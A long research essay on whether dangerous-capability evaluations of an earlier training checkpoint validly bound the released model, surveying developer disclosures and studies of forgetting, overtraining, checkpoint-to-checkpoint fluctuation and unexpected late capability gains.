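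An early checkpoint's failure in the protein-design runs doesn't reliably show that a later model would also fail, because the model may have become more capable with further training. This is a particular concern here because the checkpoint got stuck in loops of checking. That is a problem of work habits, and later reinforcement learning that rewards finished work might fix it without teaching the model any biology. The protein-design runs can't show whether the final snapshot still had the habit.

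Even for the early snapshot, the failures may reflect poor elicitation more than a lack of capability. A user who saw the model making no progress could tell it to stop checking and submit its designs by hour 20, or could manage the schedule and leave the technical work to the model. Anthropic describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as difficult and error-prone, even for expert researchers, but a well-resourced team trying to build a weapon would have strong reason to persist. CB-2 concerns whether the model can replace a scarce specialist, so needing constant supervision does count against it, but needing one extra line in the prompt hardly does.

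Anthropic also tested a variant of the RNA task, in which it gave each model eight graded reports from earlier attempts and asked it to improve on them. Over eight attempts, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on every measure except one. This fits the idea that Opus 5 gets less out of long, iterative work, and it is somewhat firmer evidence than the protein-design result because it rests on more runs. The protein-design runs differed dramatically, but they have the least data behind them.

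Anthropic said the experiments were small and not run at scale. They give good reason to suspect that Mythos 5 is stronger at this kind of work, but they can't support an upper bound on what the released Opus 5 can do. The obvious remedy would have been to repeat the campaign with the final snapshot. Five more runs at full budget would cost $50,000 and could all take place on the same day. Some of them could include an instruction to stop checking and deliver.

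### What other developers disclose

xAI gave readers less to work with in 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company disclosed that it had run every evaluation on "a near-final release checkpoint". It gave no reason for applying the results to the released model and didn't describe what changed in between. It concluded that the model's dangerous capabilities approached those of the larger Grok 4 but remained below them.

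The scores xAI later published for Grok 4 allow a rough check of whether Grok 4 Fast was below it. On CyBench, Grok 4 Fast solved 30% of the challenges and Grok 4 solved 43%, which leaves reasonable room for growth late in training. On multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, Grok 4 Fast scored 85.2% and Grok 4 scored 87%. On the cyber questions from the same benchmark, Grok 4 Fast was ahead, 81.4% to 79%. A difference of a point or two is weak evidence, because the figures come from reports more than six months apart and the test conditions may have differed. Still, the knowledge tests showed little or no margin between the models, even without counting whatever the last part of training added.

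By 2026, xAI had changed its practice. It evaluated Grok 4.20 throughout training and reported results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it stated otherwise, so the automated tests need no argument about later training. Outside evaluators tested an early version for refusals and deceptive behaviour. Late safety training is likely to change those behaviours, so applying the outside findings to the released model still requires a justification, which xAI did not give.

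When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare scores in older reports directly with current ones, because its graders, datasets and policies change over time. The same problem can affect other cross-report comparisons, like the one between the two Grok models. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark nearly three weeks after launch because it had misconfigured the test. When it updated some of its alignment tests, it published results for Astra on the new versions. Developers could likewise compare two checkpoints of one model by publishing results for both on the same version of a test.

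Less public information is available about Google's and Meta's 2025 models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared the safety disclosures of eight developers. It recorded that Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5), xAI (Grok 4) and the Chinese company Z.ai (GLM-4.6) had run their final rounds of safety evaluations on the version they released. It did not record this for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4.

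A missing entry doesn't show that Google or Meta tested one version and shipped another. Even where a model has a favourable entry, the slower human trials may have used an earlier checkpoint. A company's practice can also vary between models. Grok 4 has a favourable entry, but xAI tested Grok 4 Fast on a near-final checkpoint.

Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but the Future of Life Institute found no details of their methods or scope. This omission matters more than the missing checkpoint, because without those details a reader would learn very little from knowing which checkpoint Meta tested.

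Google disclosed more, including its use of alert thresholds, which give early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous capability level. The gap between the alert threshold and that level could serve as an allowance for capability gains before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In cybersecurity, it had crossed the alert threshold for one level without reaching the level itself. This left a smaller allowance in cybersecurity, so a difference between the tested and released checkpoints would have mattered more there.

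The table lists the cases where a developer tested a different checkpoint or setting from the one it released. The last column includes only comparisons the developer offered to support carrying the result over.

| Developer and model | Tested version | Released version | Stated justification | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Near-final checkpoint, for preparedness tests and external red-teaming | December 5 release | An employee's reply, which thezvi reproduced: the tests certify safety and do not showcase ability | None in the reply |
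| OpenAI, o3-mini | Near-final checkpoint, for red-teaming and two persuasion tests | Launched checkpoint | Small post-training changes on the same base model | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | gpt-5-thinking in its ordinary setting | The same model with parallel computing | Results are "strong proxies" | None; OpenAI did not rerun the safety tests |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Several snapshots, including the release candidate | Final snapshot | Counting every snapshot's scores is conservative | Many results come from the top-scoring snapshot |
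| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, AI research tests | Earlier snapshot | Final snapshot | Anthropic assessed it to be representative | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, protein design | Early snapshot, two runs | Final snapshot | The failures expose limits that narrower tests miss | None between snapshots; one run by Mythos 5 |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | Near-final checkpoint, for all tests | Released checkpoint | None | None |
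| xAI, Grok 4.20, outside tests | Early version | Final deployed checkpoint | None | None |

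## Do capabilities rise steadily during pretraining?

A developer who applies a result from one checkpoint to another has to assume something about how capability changes during training. The simplest assumption is that capability only rises, so a test of a late checkpoint also covers every earlier checkpoint it was trained from. This can fail even in pretraining, where it looks most plausible because the training loss, the standard measure of progress, tends to fall smoothly. Individual abilities can rise and fall while the loss keeps improving.

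The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over all the text in training. Suppose virology papers make up 0.1% of that text. If the loss on them rises by 0.5 while the loss on everything else falls by 0.001, the average still falls by about 0.0005, and a developer watching the loss curve would see ordinary progress.

Average test scores can also hide declines, as with the two checkpoints that each answered 30 questions correctly. To expose such losses, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) expresses any change in accuracy as the share of questions a model newly gets right minus the share it newly gets wrong. *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) argues that scores on whole tasks can't reveal the general forgetting of facts.

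A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better score on a particular task either. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that the loss of chemical language models fell as their size, data or computing grew, while their performance on practical tasks varied widely. The paper suggests testing candidate checkpoints on a small set of questions from the relevant task. A developer worried about virology would therefore need to measure virology scores at several checkpoints rather than infer them from the loss curve.

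### Facts that a model learns and then forgets

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied forgetting as it happened by resuming the pretraining of OLMo models, the predecessors of Olmo 3, from three checkpoints. They inserted passages about invented people and places into the training data. In one condition, they repeated each passage ten times at intervals of 100 steps. After each step, they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct words in fill-in-the-blank sentences.

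The probability jumped each time the model trained on a passage, then fell. Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed, so the model lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The model retains a fact if it trains on it again before the last gain has disappeared. If the gaps between exposures are too long, the gains never build up, however long pretraining lasts.

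Models can forget even common facts during pretraining. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia and tested one with a billion parameters every 20,000 steps. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, and it learned 8% of the rarest facts. The team counted a fact as known if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, so some of these losses may be borderline answers that changed from one test to the next.

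*Hubble* (2025), by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, gives stronger evidence that a model can lose what it learned earlier in pretraining. The team trained six models with a billion weights each, inserting book passages, biographies and test questions at different stages of pretraining and repeating some of them up to 256 times. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, earlier checkpoints showed that they had memorised the material, but the finished model did not. A model that saw the insertions only in the last quarter remembered more than one that saw the same material spread over the whole run.

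So an early checkpoint can hold specific knowledge that the final one appears to lack. If the inserted text had been a weapons protocol, a reassuring test result on the final checkpoint would be weak evidence that an older copy on a company server lacked it too. Wei and colleagues caution that their basic tests give only a lower bound on what a model has memorised, so some of the apparent loss could be due to the elicitation gap.

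A score can also fall without any loss of skill. In their experiments, seeing a question once was enough to raise accuracy on some benchmarks, but the models mostly did no better on questions they hadn't seen. If test questions leak into the early training data, the score may rise and then fade as the model forgets the answers.

### Competition between data sources

Different kinds of training text compete for a model's limited capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text in different proportions, then asked the models for details such as a person's birthplace or employer.

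A model with 410 million weights had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% or less of the training mixture, and more training barely helped. Its accuracy reached 80% when they made up 40%. With a mixture of 20% biographies, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of them even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever is worth most for the space it needs. Storing a biography reduces the loss only when the model has to predict text from that biography. If such text is rare, the model lowers its average loss more by using the space for patterns in web text. A larger model has space for both, so it starts learning biographies when they make up a smaller share of the training data.

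If a developer raises the share of biology text partway through training, that share could cross the threshold, and the model might then start to pick up material it had failed to learn over a much longer period before the change. Extrapolating from the earlier, nearly flat scores would not predict this jump.

New material can also displace similar old material. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive or Forgetful?*, taught 23 types of fact, one after another, to the older models BERT and GPT-2. Learning a closely related type damaged the model's memory of an earlier one. Sometimes the earlier knowledge seemed to vanish, then came back quickly once the model moved on to something unrelated. A test in that interval would have missed this knowledge.

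### The last stretch of pretraining

Near the end of pretraining, developers often change the data, as the Olmo 3 team did for midtraining, and lower the learning rate. Since Wei and colleagues found that models remember late material best, a short final stage can matter more than its share of the tokens suggests. A developer that tests a checkpoint from before midtraining therefore can't conclude that later capability gains will be small just because the model has already trained on 98% of the tokens.

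A test of the base model might miss part of what midtraining added, because some of the effect may appear only after post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a simple theoretical argument that midtraining acts mainly by giving post-training a better starting point, from which the model can learn more and forget less.

A model can keep learning even when a low learning rate makes each update small. Gottesman and colleagues found that their model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. Small updates also disturb less of what the model has already learned. Chang and colleagues found that forgetting slowed in their latest checkpoint, and traced this to the lower learning rate.

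Capabilities can also drop during a loss spike, when the loss suddenly jumps and then usually comes back down as training continues. A checkpoint saved during a spike may score well below its neighbours, so its result is a poor basis for an upper bound. The developer can avoid this by checking the loss record before choosing a checkpoint to test. It should still retest the skill it cares about after a spike, because the average loss can recover before some skills do.

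### Abilities that appear suddenly

When a test gives credit only for complete success, a score can stay near zero for most of training and then shoot up, even if the underlying skill improved steadily. For example, if a laboratory task has ten steps, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60%.

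The last of these improvements is only from 90% to 95% per step, but it raises the success rate by 25 points. The virology exam's all-or-nothing format has a similar but smaller effect. A developer that also scores the individual steps can anticipate the rise in the success rate.

Facts can appear abruptly in a model's answers for a similar reason. Chang and colleagues propose that each encounter with a fact raises the probability of the right answer a little, and that the model gives that answer only once the probability is high enough. Until then, a test that records the probability can detect progress that a test of the answer alone would miss.

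Better scoring won't smooth out every jump, though. Gu and colleagues checked the loss on their biographies, which gives partial credit for a nearly right prediction, and found the same sharp transitions. In their experiments, the models went from storing almost nothing to storing a great deal. Whether a jump comes from the scoring or the model, users of a later checkpoint get a system that can do something the tested one couldn't do reliably.

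### Wobble between neighbouring checkpoints

Much of the rise and fall in scores is short-lived. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tested seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters on nine categories of task. They tested every saved checkpoint except the untrained starting point. The checkpoints were several hundred to about a thousand training steps apart.

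Scores generally improved over the long run, but in every category except translation they rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next until the end of pretraining. The table gives the 13-billion-parameter model's results over the last 20% of its checkpoints, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task category | Average score | Standard deviation across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.507 | 0.029 |
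| Identifying the people and things a text mentions | 0.403 | 0.025 |
| Human examinations | 0.547 | 0.021 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.820 | 0.017 |
| Question answering | 0.579 | 0.012 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.261 | 0.005 |
| All categories together | 0.477 | 0.006 |

On the multiple-choice tests, the difference between two checkpoints picked at random from this stretch would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. In the worked example earlier, the developer's margin was just under 0.08, so a swing of two standard deviations would use all of it. The overall average is much steadier because rises in some categories offset falls in others. A developer that reports a stable average may therefore be overlooking large swings on the one test that matters. (The standard deviations also include any slow improvement over the period, so they slightly overstate pure wobble.)

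The model's answers to individual questions kept switching between right and wrong, in some cases long after the early part of training. Such a question is probably near the limit of the model's ability, and a user who rephrases it or tries several times may get the right answer even from a checkpoint that failed it in testing. In the earlier equation, part of the fluctuation in scores is a change in the elicitation gap. A developer that wants an upper bound should use a score near the top of the range across checkpoints, rather than the score of whichever checkpoint it happened to test.

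A single checkpoint can mislead more on some tests than on others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared 12 pairs of models in which one model had an extra stage of training on synthetic data. Averaging over several checkpoints instead of using one reversed which model scored higher in five or six pairs on a grammar test, but in none on a broader set of tasks. The grammar differences between paired models were only a few points, less than the scores varied within a single run.

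Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints is also the simplest way to tell a lasting decline from a short-term fluctuation. If the average of ten checkpoints falls and stays down, the model has probably lost some capability, at least under that way of testing. But some losses outlast short-term fluctuations and still reverse. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that when a small OLMo 2 model was trained further on facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, recovered as it learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. A developer would need tests from all three phases to see this pattern.

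Nishida and colleagues also tried averaging the checkpoints' weights into a single merged model. Scores then fluctuated less and, in most categories, were higher. A developer that releases a merged model therefore can't treat one checkpoint's score, or even the average of all the checkpoints' scores, as an upper bound on the merged model's score.

### When longer pretraining gives a worse fine-tuned model

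The lasting declines described so far are losses of particular facts. Longer pretraining can also make a model worse across a range of tasks, but only after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three runs.

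In one study, a model kept improving on every task tested before fine-tuning, up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The checkpoints were far enough apart for the long-term trend to outweigh short-term fluctuations. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on an instruction-following test, and over 2% lower on several reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Its performance was about the same as that of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

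Springer and colleagues attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the models with more pretraining lost more of what they had learned. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, though less randomly. At first, extra pretraining adds more than this disturbance takes away, but past a certain point the loss is larger than the gain.

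The finding weakens bounds that a developer draws from a base model. In an invented example, an early checkpoint scores 0.28 on a dangerous task before fine-tuning and 0.36 after, while a late checkpoint scores 0.30 before and 0.34 after. If the threshold is 0.35, fine-tuning puts the early checkpoint above it but leaves the late one below. A developer who fine-tuned only the late checkpoint could wrongly conclude from its higher base score that every earlier checkpoint would also stay below the threshold after fine-tuning.

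If a developer uses an early checkpoint's result to bound a later model's capability, overtraining would make that inference safer. Relying on this would be unwise, because the measured effect is only a few percent and a different fine-tuning method might remove it. If the late checkpoint could reach 0.37 with gentler training, its score of 0.34 reflects a larger elicitation gap rather than a loss of capability.

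There is good evidence that gentler fine-tuning methods do less damage. Springer and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate could reduce the damage, though sometimes the model learned the new task less well. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had models generate text resembling their own pretraining data and penalised them for changing their predictions on it during fine-tuning. This almost eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity. A developer that fine-tunes a model to find its highest score should try such methods before treating a low score as a bound.

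Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) later also questioned whether the number of tokens is the real cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, they point to the fall in the learning rate during pretraining. They examined models whose developers had held the rate constant for a long time and then lowered it. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when it fell. In one of these models, SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

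OLMo-1B's learning rate fell throughout its run, so its later checkpoints had been trained on more tokens and also had a lower rate. Springer and colleagues had recognised this problem and trained much smaller models from scratch, lowering the rate to zero each time. They still found overtraining, which suggests that the final learning rate is not the whole explanation, although the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partly correlational. If they are right, two checkpoints close together in time could respond very differently to fine-tuning because one came before the drop in the learning rate and the other after.

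Marek and colleagues' explanation is that a small model trained for long enough runs out of capacity, and can then take in new material only by overwriting the old. They found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. This fits another finding by Springer and colleagues, that OLMo models with 7 billion weights showed no overtraining at up to 3 trillion tokens.

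### How far small open models can guide frontier developers

Most of this evidence comes from models with a few million to 13 billion weights. One reason is that few developers publish checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, as *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) notes. The companies with the most capable models can run the same tests on their own saved checkpoints, but outsiders have to extrapolate from these smaller models.

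Overtraining is probably the hardest result to extrapolate. It appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500 tokens per weight, whereas the 7-billion-weight models were trained on about 430 tokens per weight and the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 on about 170. If the effect depends on this ratio, a very large model may never reach the ratio at which overtraining appears. Small commercial models could, since Marek and colleagues cite ratios of up to 60,000 for models designed to need little compute to run. But the tokens-per-weight rule is a guess from a handful of models, and it would be less useful if Rofin and colleagues are right about the learning rate.

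Larger models should also forget facts less. Chang and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure to a fact than one with 1 billion, and Wei and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer repetitions to memorise a text. But this difference also makes small models poor predictors of how much a larger model will improve. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model may learn nothing from a source that a large one learns well, so a developer that tests a new data mixture on a small model could see no gain in biology, then see a large gain in the full run.

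There is less reason to expect fluctuations in scores between checkpoints to shrink as models get larger. Nishida and colleagues found no consistent reduction across models with 150 million to 13 billion weights. A frontier model's scores could still be steadier, but its developer would have to show this by testing a series of the model's checkpoints on the dangerous tasks.

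## Do capabilities rise steadily during post-training?

In the week-1 example, all the training between the tested checkpoint A and the released model B is post-training. Pretraining has a single objective and a very broad mixture of text, while post-training uses a series of narrower objectives on narrower data. Each of these objectives can raise one ability and lower another, so B may have lost skills that A had or gained skills that nobody intended to teach it.

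### Why training on one skill changes others

A model uses the same weights for many skills. Each training step adjusts them to improve performance on the current examples, without measuring the effect on skills those examples don't use. An adjustment that helps with the new data will often help with earlier data that resembles it. If the new data is very different, the weights can drift away from values that suited the earlier data, which lowers performance on it.

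O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) that a model forgets more the further an update moves it. Their own experiments are consistent with this. They taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a certain metal melts when it gets cold, and then asked it new questions about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating a single statement of it, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples of each fact.

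Repeating one sentence also changed the weights more than the varied examples did, which may explain part of the difference. The team did not control for this.

In a further experiment, the team taught the model one fact and then ten others, varying the teaching method separately for each part. The model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples. The teaching method for the first fact made no clear difference. So a developer that knows exactly how A learned a skill still needs to look at the training between A and B to tell how much of that skill B will keep.

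After twenty rounds of varied examples, the model's average score on 100 items unrelated to the invented facts, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, also fell, from 81.0% to 62.3%. A loss this large would be surprising in commercial post-training, which uses far more varied data than a stream of false facts and usually includes material meant to preserve general skills.

The training method matters too. Reinforcement learning builds on the model's own attempts, which is one reason to expect it to cause less drift than supervised fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues tested a related contrast, using a copy of the model with the fact to be learned in its prompt as the teacher. A student trained on the teacher's answers later got 13% of questions about earlier facts right, while a student trained on its own answers with the teacher's corrections got 27% to 31%. But plain fine-tuning on varied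 examples did better than either, so training on a model's own answers doesn't guarantee the least forgetting.

### How widely the losses spread

A developer that checks only for lost knowledge may miss larger changes elsewhere. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights on mixtures of general material with legal or medical material. They then compared each model with its starting version on 28 benchmarks, grouped by what the model can do, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions.

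The table shows the Llama models' results after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture. Changes are relative to the starting score, so a 10% fall would take a score of 50 to 45.

| Capability | Change |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and basic skills | −4.3% |
| Reasoning | −8.2% |
| Use of tools | −7.2% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% |
| Covering what the answer should contain | −14.1% |
| Keeping track of a conversation over several turns | −16.6% |
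| Working in other languages | up to −29.4% |

The pattern matters for dangerous-capability testing because a long uplift trial depends on several of these abilities at once. A biologist who works with a model for three days needs it to answer virology questions correctly and to keep track of decisions made on the first morning. Training that damaged or repaired the model's handling of long conversations could greatly change its trial results while barely changing its exam score.

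In a comparison with matched training conditions, preference tuning lowered scores by about 2.7% on average, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 12.66%. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma lost 11.3% on knowledge and basic skills, while Qwen stayed stable on those but got worse in other languages. Model size was a poor predictor of how much a model would lose capabilities.

Thede and colleagues started from finished assistants and adapted them with one fixed recipe, as a law firm customizing a model might. A developer that tunes its own pipeline and checks for losses along the way would probably preserve more of the model's abilities. Thede and colleagues also compared models only before and after whole stages, so their results can't show when within a stage an ability fell.

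*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports more reassuring results. The study tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method, including many widely used open models, on 12 benchmarks, and recorded whether the answer to each question changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with the larger losses on questions about culture and factual knowledge. Instruction tuning and reasoning training that began from base models produced moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic.

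Most of the tests were multiple-choice, so Harmon and colleagues corrected for lucky guesses. If a is the accuracy before training, b the accuracy after, and k the number of options, they estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

If a model scores 70% on four-option questions at both checkpoints, the correction for guessing is 3% of questions. If 10% went from right to wrong, the corrected figure would be 7%. The correction is probably too small, because it treats a later error as equally likely on every question. If the model guesses on the same hard questions both times, chance alone would turn 7.5% of all questions from right to wrong. The true amount of forgetting may therefore be lower than the reported figures.

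The losses were larger when the training data was narrow. Models trained heavily on code reasoning forgot a lot and gained little elsewhere, while some trained on a broad mixture forgot less and gained more. But once a model had already been instruction-tuned, no single factor reliably predicted the effect of further large-scale training. A developer would therefore have trouble estimating C_B − C_A from just the type and amount of training, such as two weeks on code.

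Longer training on one task might also add to the losses on others. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on code, mathematics or common-sense questions, then tested them on the other two subjects. The models' written reasoning grew longer at first, then shrank as they mastered the task. Performance on the other subjects began to fall quickly at about the time the reasoning was longest, and kept falling with more training. This is weak evidence, because the paper shows the decline only in a chart, without numbers in the text, and its lists of models don't match. Still, if a model's reasoning starts to shorten during a run, the developer could retest skills outside the training task, since the earlier results may no longer describe them.

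### Problems that a model solves and later fails

A model can lose the ability to solve particular problems even while its total score rises. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared published reasoning models with the models they were trained from. OpenR1-7B solved 56.6% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level questions, while its starting model solved 42.5%. But OpenR1-7B also failed some problems that the starting model had solved, and these made up 9.2% of the benchmark. It must therefore have solved another 23.3% that the starting model had failed, since it ended up 14.1 points ahead.

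Li and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights themselves, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and saved eight checkpoints from each run. They counted every question that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the last one got wrong. Depending on the model and the benchmark, these made up between 6.4% and 56.1% of all questions. (The paper's abstract calls them shares of the final model's errors, but its definition makes them shares of the whole benchmark.)

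The highest figures, 38.9% to 56.1%, are weak evidence of forgetting because guessing could account for all of them. They come from GPQA, a science test with four options per question. A model that guessed independently at every checkpoint would have about a 65% chance of getting a given question right at least once in the first seven checkpoints and wrong at the last, though real guesses are less independent than this.

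Luck is a less plausible explanation on tests where the model has to produce its own answer. On OlympiadBench, between 15.0% and 19.0% of problems were solved at some checkpoint but not at the end of training. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 39.7% of the problems at the end of reinforcement learning, but 58.7% at one or more checkpoints. Some of these reversals are still the kind of fluctuation that occurs in pretraining. Each checkpoint gave one answer per problem, so a tiny change in the weights could flip a borderline case.

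The results of a second experiment are harder to explain by borderline answers alone. It compared 64 attempts at each problem by the final checkpoint of a 7-billion-weight model with 64 attempts split evenly among the last eight checkpoints. The eight checkpoints together solved over 19 percentage points more of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 4 points more of the 2025 problems. Each checkpoint had only eight attempts, so some earlier checkpoints were probably much better than the last one at particular problems. However, AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 19-point difference is about six problems.

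These results come from small models trained on about 4,000 problems, and a frontier developer's run would be much larger and more varied. But the basic pattern also appears at the frontier, where Anthropic found that different snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 were strongest in different domains.

For a developer, the most useful figure may be the share of problems that at least one checkpoint has solved. Suppose A fails the hardest step of a weapons-related task, but an earlier checkpoint completed it. A's failure is then poor evidence that B will fail, because the training run has already produced weights that could complete that step. Someone with access to several checkpoints could also use the best one for each step and do better than with any single checkpoint.

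### Late gains from ordinary training

An earlier negative result is safer to rely on if the model forgets capabilities later in training, and less safe if it gains them. Such gains can come from training with no harmful content. The clearest demonstration is *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which studied four models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. The study paired harmless tasks with dangerous ones that need nearly the same movements, such as inserting an object into a slot and inserting it into an electrical socket.

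The team trained the models only on harmless tasks, using 100 demonstrations of each of ten tasks and no dangerous instructions. It then tested an early and a final checkpoint of each model in simulation, on both the harmless tasks and their dangerous versions. Success on the dangerous versions rose along with success on the harmless ones. For π0, the strongest of the four models, success rose from 0% to 34% at putting something harmful into a drink, and from 1% to 31% at pouring a flammable liquid near a heat source.

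A tester who saw only π0's early checkpoint would have had little reason to worry about either task. The model failed because it was clumsy, and ordinary training fixed that. The same thing happened with a physical robot arm. After the harmless training, π0 completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. The team used safe substitutes, such as a soft mannequin in place of a baby. Training that also included examples of refusing reduced dangerous completions to 0.4%, but that is safety training, which raises the separate question of whether the model still has the skill.

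The transfer is partly a result of the design, because the team chose pairs that need the same movements. Learning to write better business software won't necessarily make a language model better at making a virus. But software skills overlap a great deal with hacking skills, and being able to plan a long project or recover from a failed step helps with almost any complicated task. So the more the later training shares with the dangerous task, the more a late gain threatens an earlier result, whatever the developer meant the training to teach.

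The study also shows that near misses can give some warning of a gain. It recorded whether the robot reached the point just before the harm would occur, even if it then dropped the object or missed. On the electrical-socket task, the final checkpoint of π0 reached that point in 80% of attempts and succeeded in 44%. Another model, NORA, succeeded slightly less often than a rival (34% against 36%) but reached that point far more often (62% against 46%). A developer that looked only at successes would rank NORA as the less dangerous model, though a small improvement in its grip could put it well ahead.

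Large language models can also improve in areas their developers weren't targeting. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by the information company Thomson Reuters further trained Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that had already been through post-training, for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final training run took three weeks. The team also reports results for Snowdon, a version of Qwen3.5-397B that it retrained to change the model's values.

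| Test | Starting model | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Legal work with tools | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| General work with tools | 85.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

The team had hoped to preserve performance outside its target areas and did not expect to improve it. A developer that estimates capability growth from its training plan could make the same mistake in a dangerous domain by assuming that a skill it isn't training will stay the same. Snowdon's results suggest that training on values can change capabilities. It scores over 21 points higher than the starting model on long documents and more than 14 points lower on legal work with tools.

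Thomson Reuters has an interest in making its method look good, though it ran all the models through the same testing software. The jump on long documents may also be partly due to the starting model's poor score. A newer Qwen model with only 35 billion weights scored 73.8, so the larger starting model may have had some problem with the test that further training fixed.

Harmon and colleagues give the same warning about gains in general. Much of the improvement they measured in base models after post-training came from better instruction-following, which let the models use what they already knew. Like o1's, this kind of gain breaks an upper bound only if the developer allowed too little for A's elicitation gap.

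### Lost access and lost knowledge

A fall in the score can mislead just as a rise can. Training may have erased the knowledge, or the model may retain it but no longer produce it when prompted. A skill that brief retraining restores still counts towards capability.

Some losses are plainly in access to a capability rather than in the capability itself. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code sometimes put the answer to a general question inside a program, where the grading software couldn't find it. Others gave a number when the test asked for the letter next to it. The software marked these answers wrong, but a person reading them would often have found the information they wanted.

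O'Neill and colleagues looked for less obvious traces in 54 cases where the model could no longer answer any test question about an invented fact. They measured the log-probability that the model assigned to a sentence stating the fact. Learning the fact had raised this number, and a median of 69% of the rise remained at the end. When the model answered incorrectly in these cases, it gave material from a more recent fact about two-thirds of the time. The newer fact seems to have interfered with recall of the older one without fully erasing it.

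The team did not try to recover these facts, and a higher probability for one sentence doesn't prove that a user could retrieve the knowledge. Other work the team cites provides stronger evidence. Kotha and colleagues (2024) found that old behaviour returned when prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data, and they suggest that fine-tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt. Holmov and colleagues (2026) studied direct edits to a model's stored facts and reversed over 70% of previously unseen edits by masking under 10% of the edited weights.

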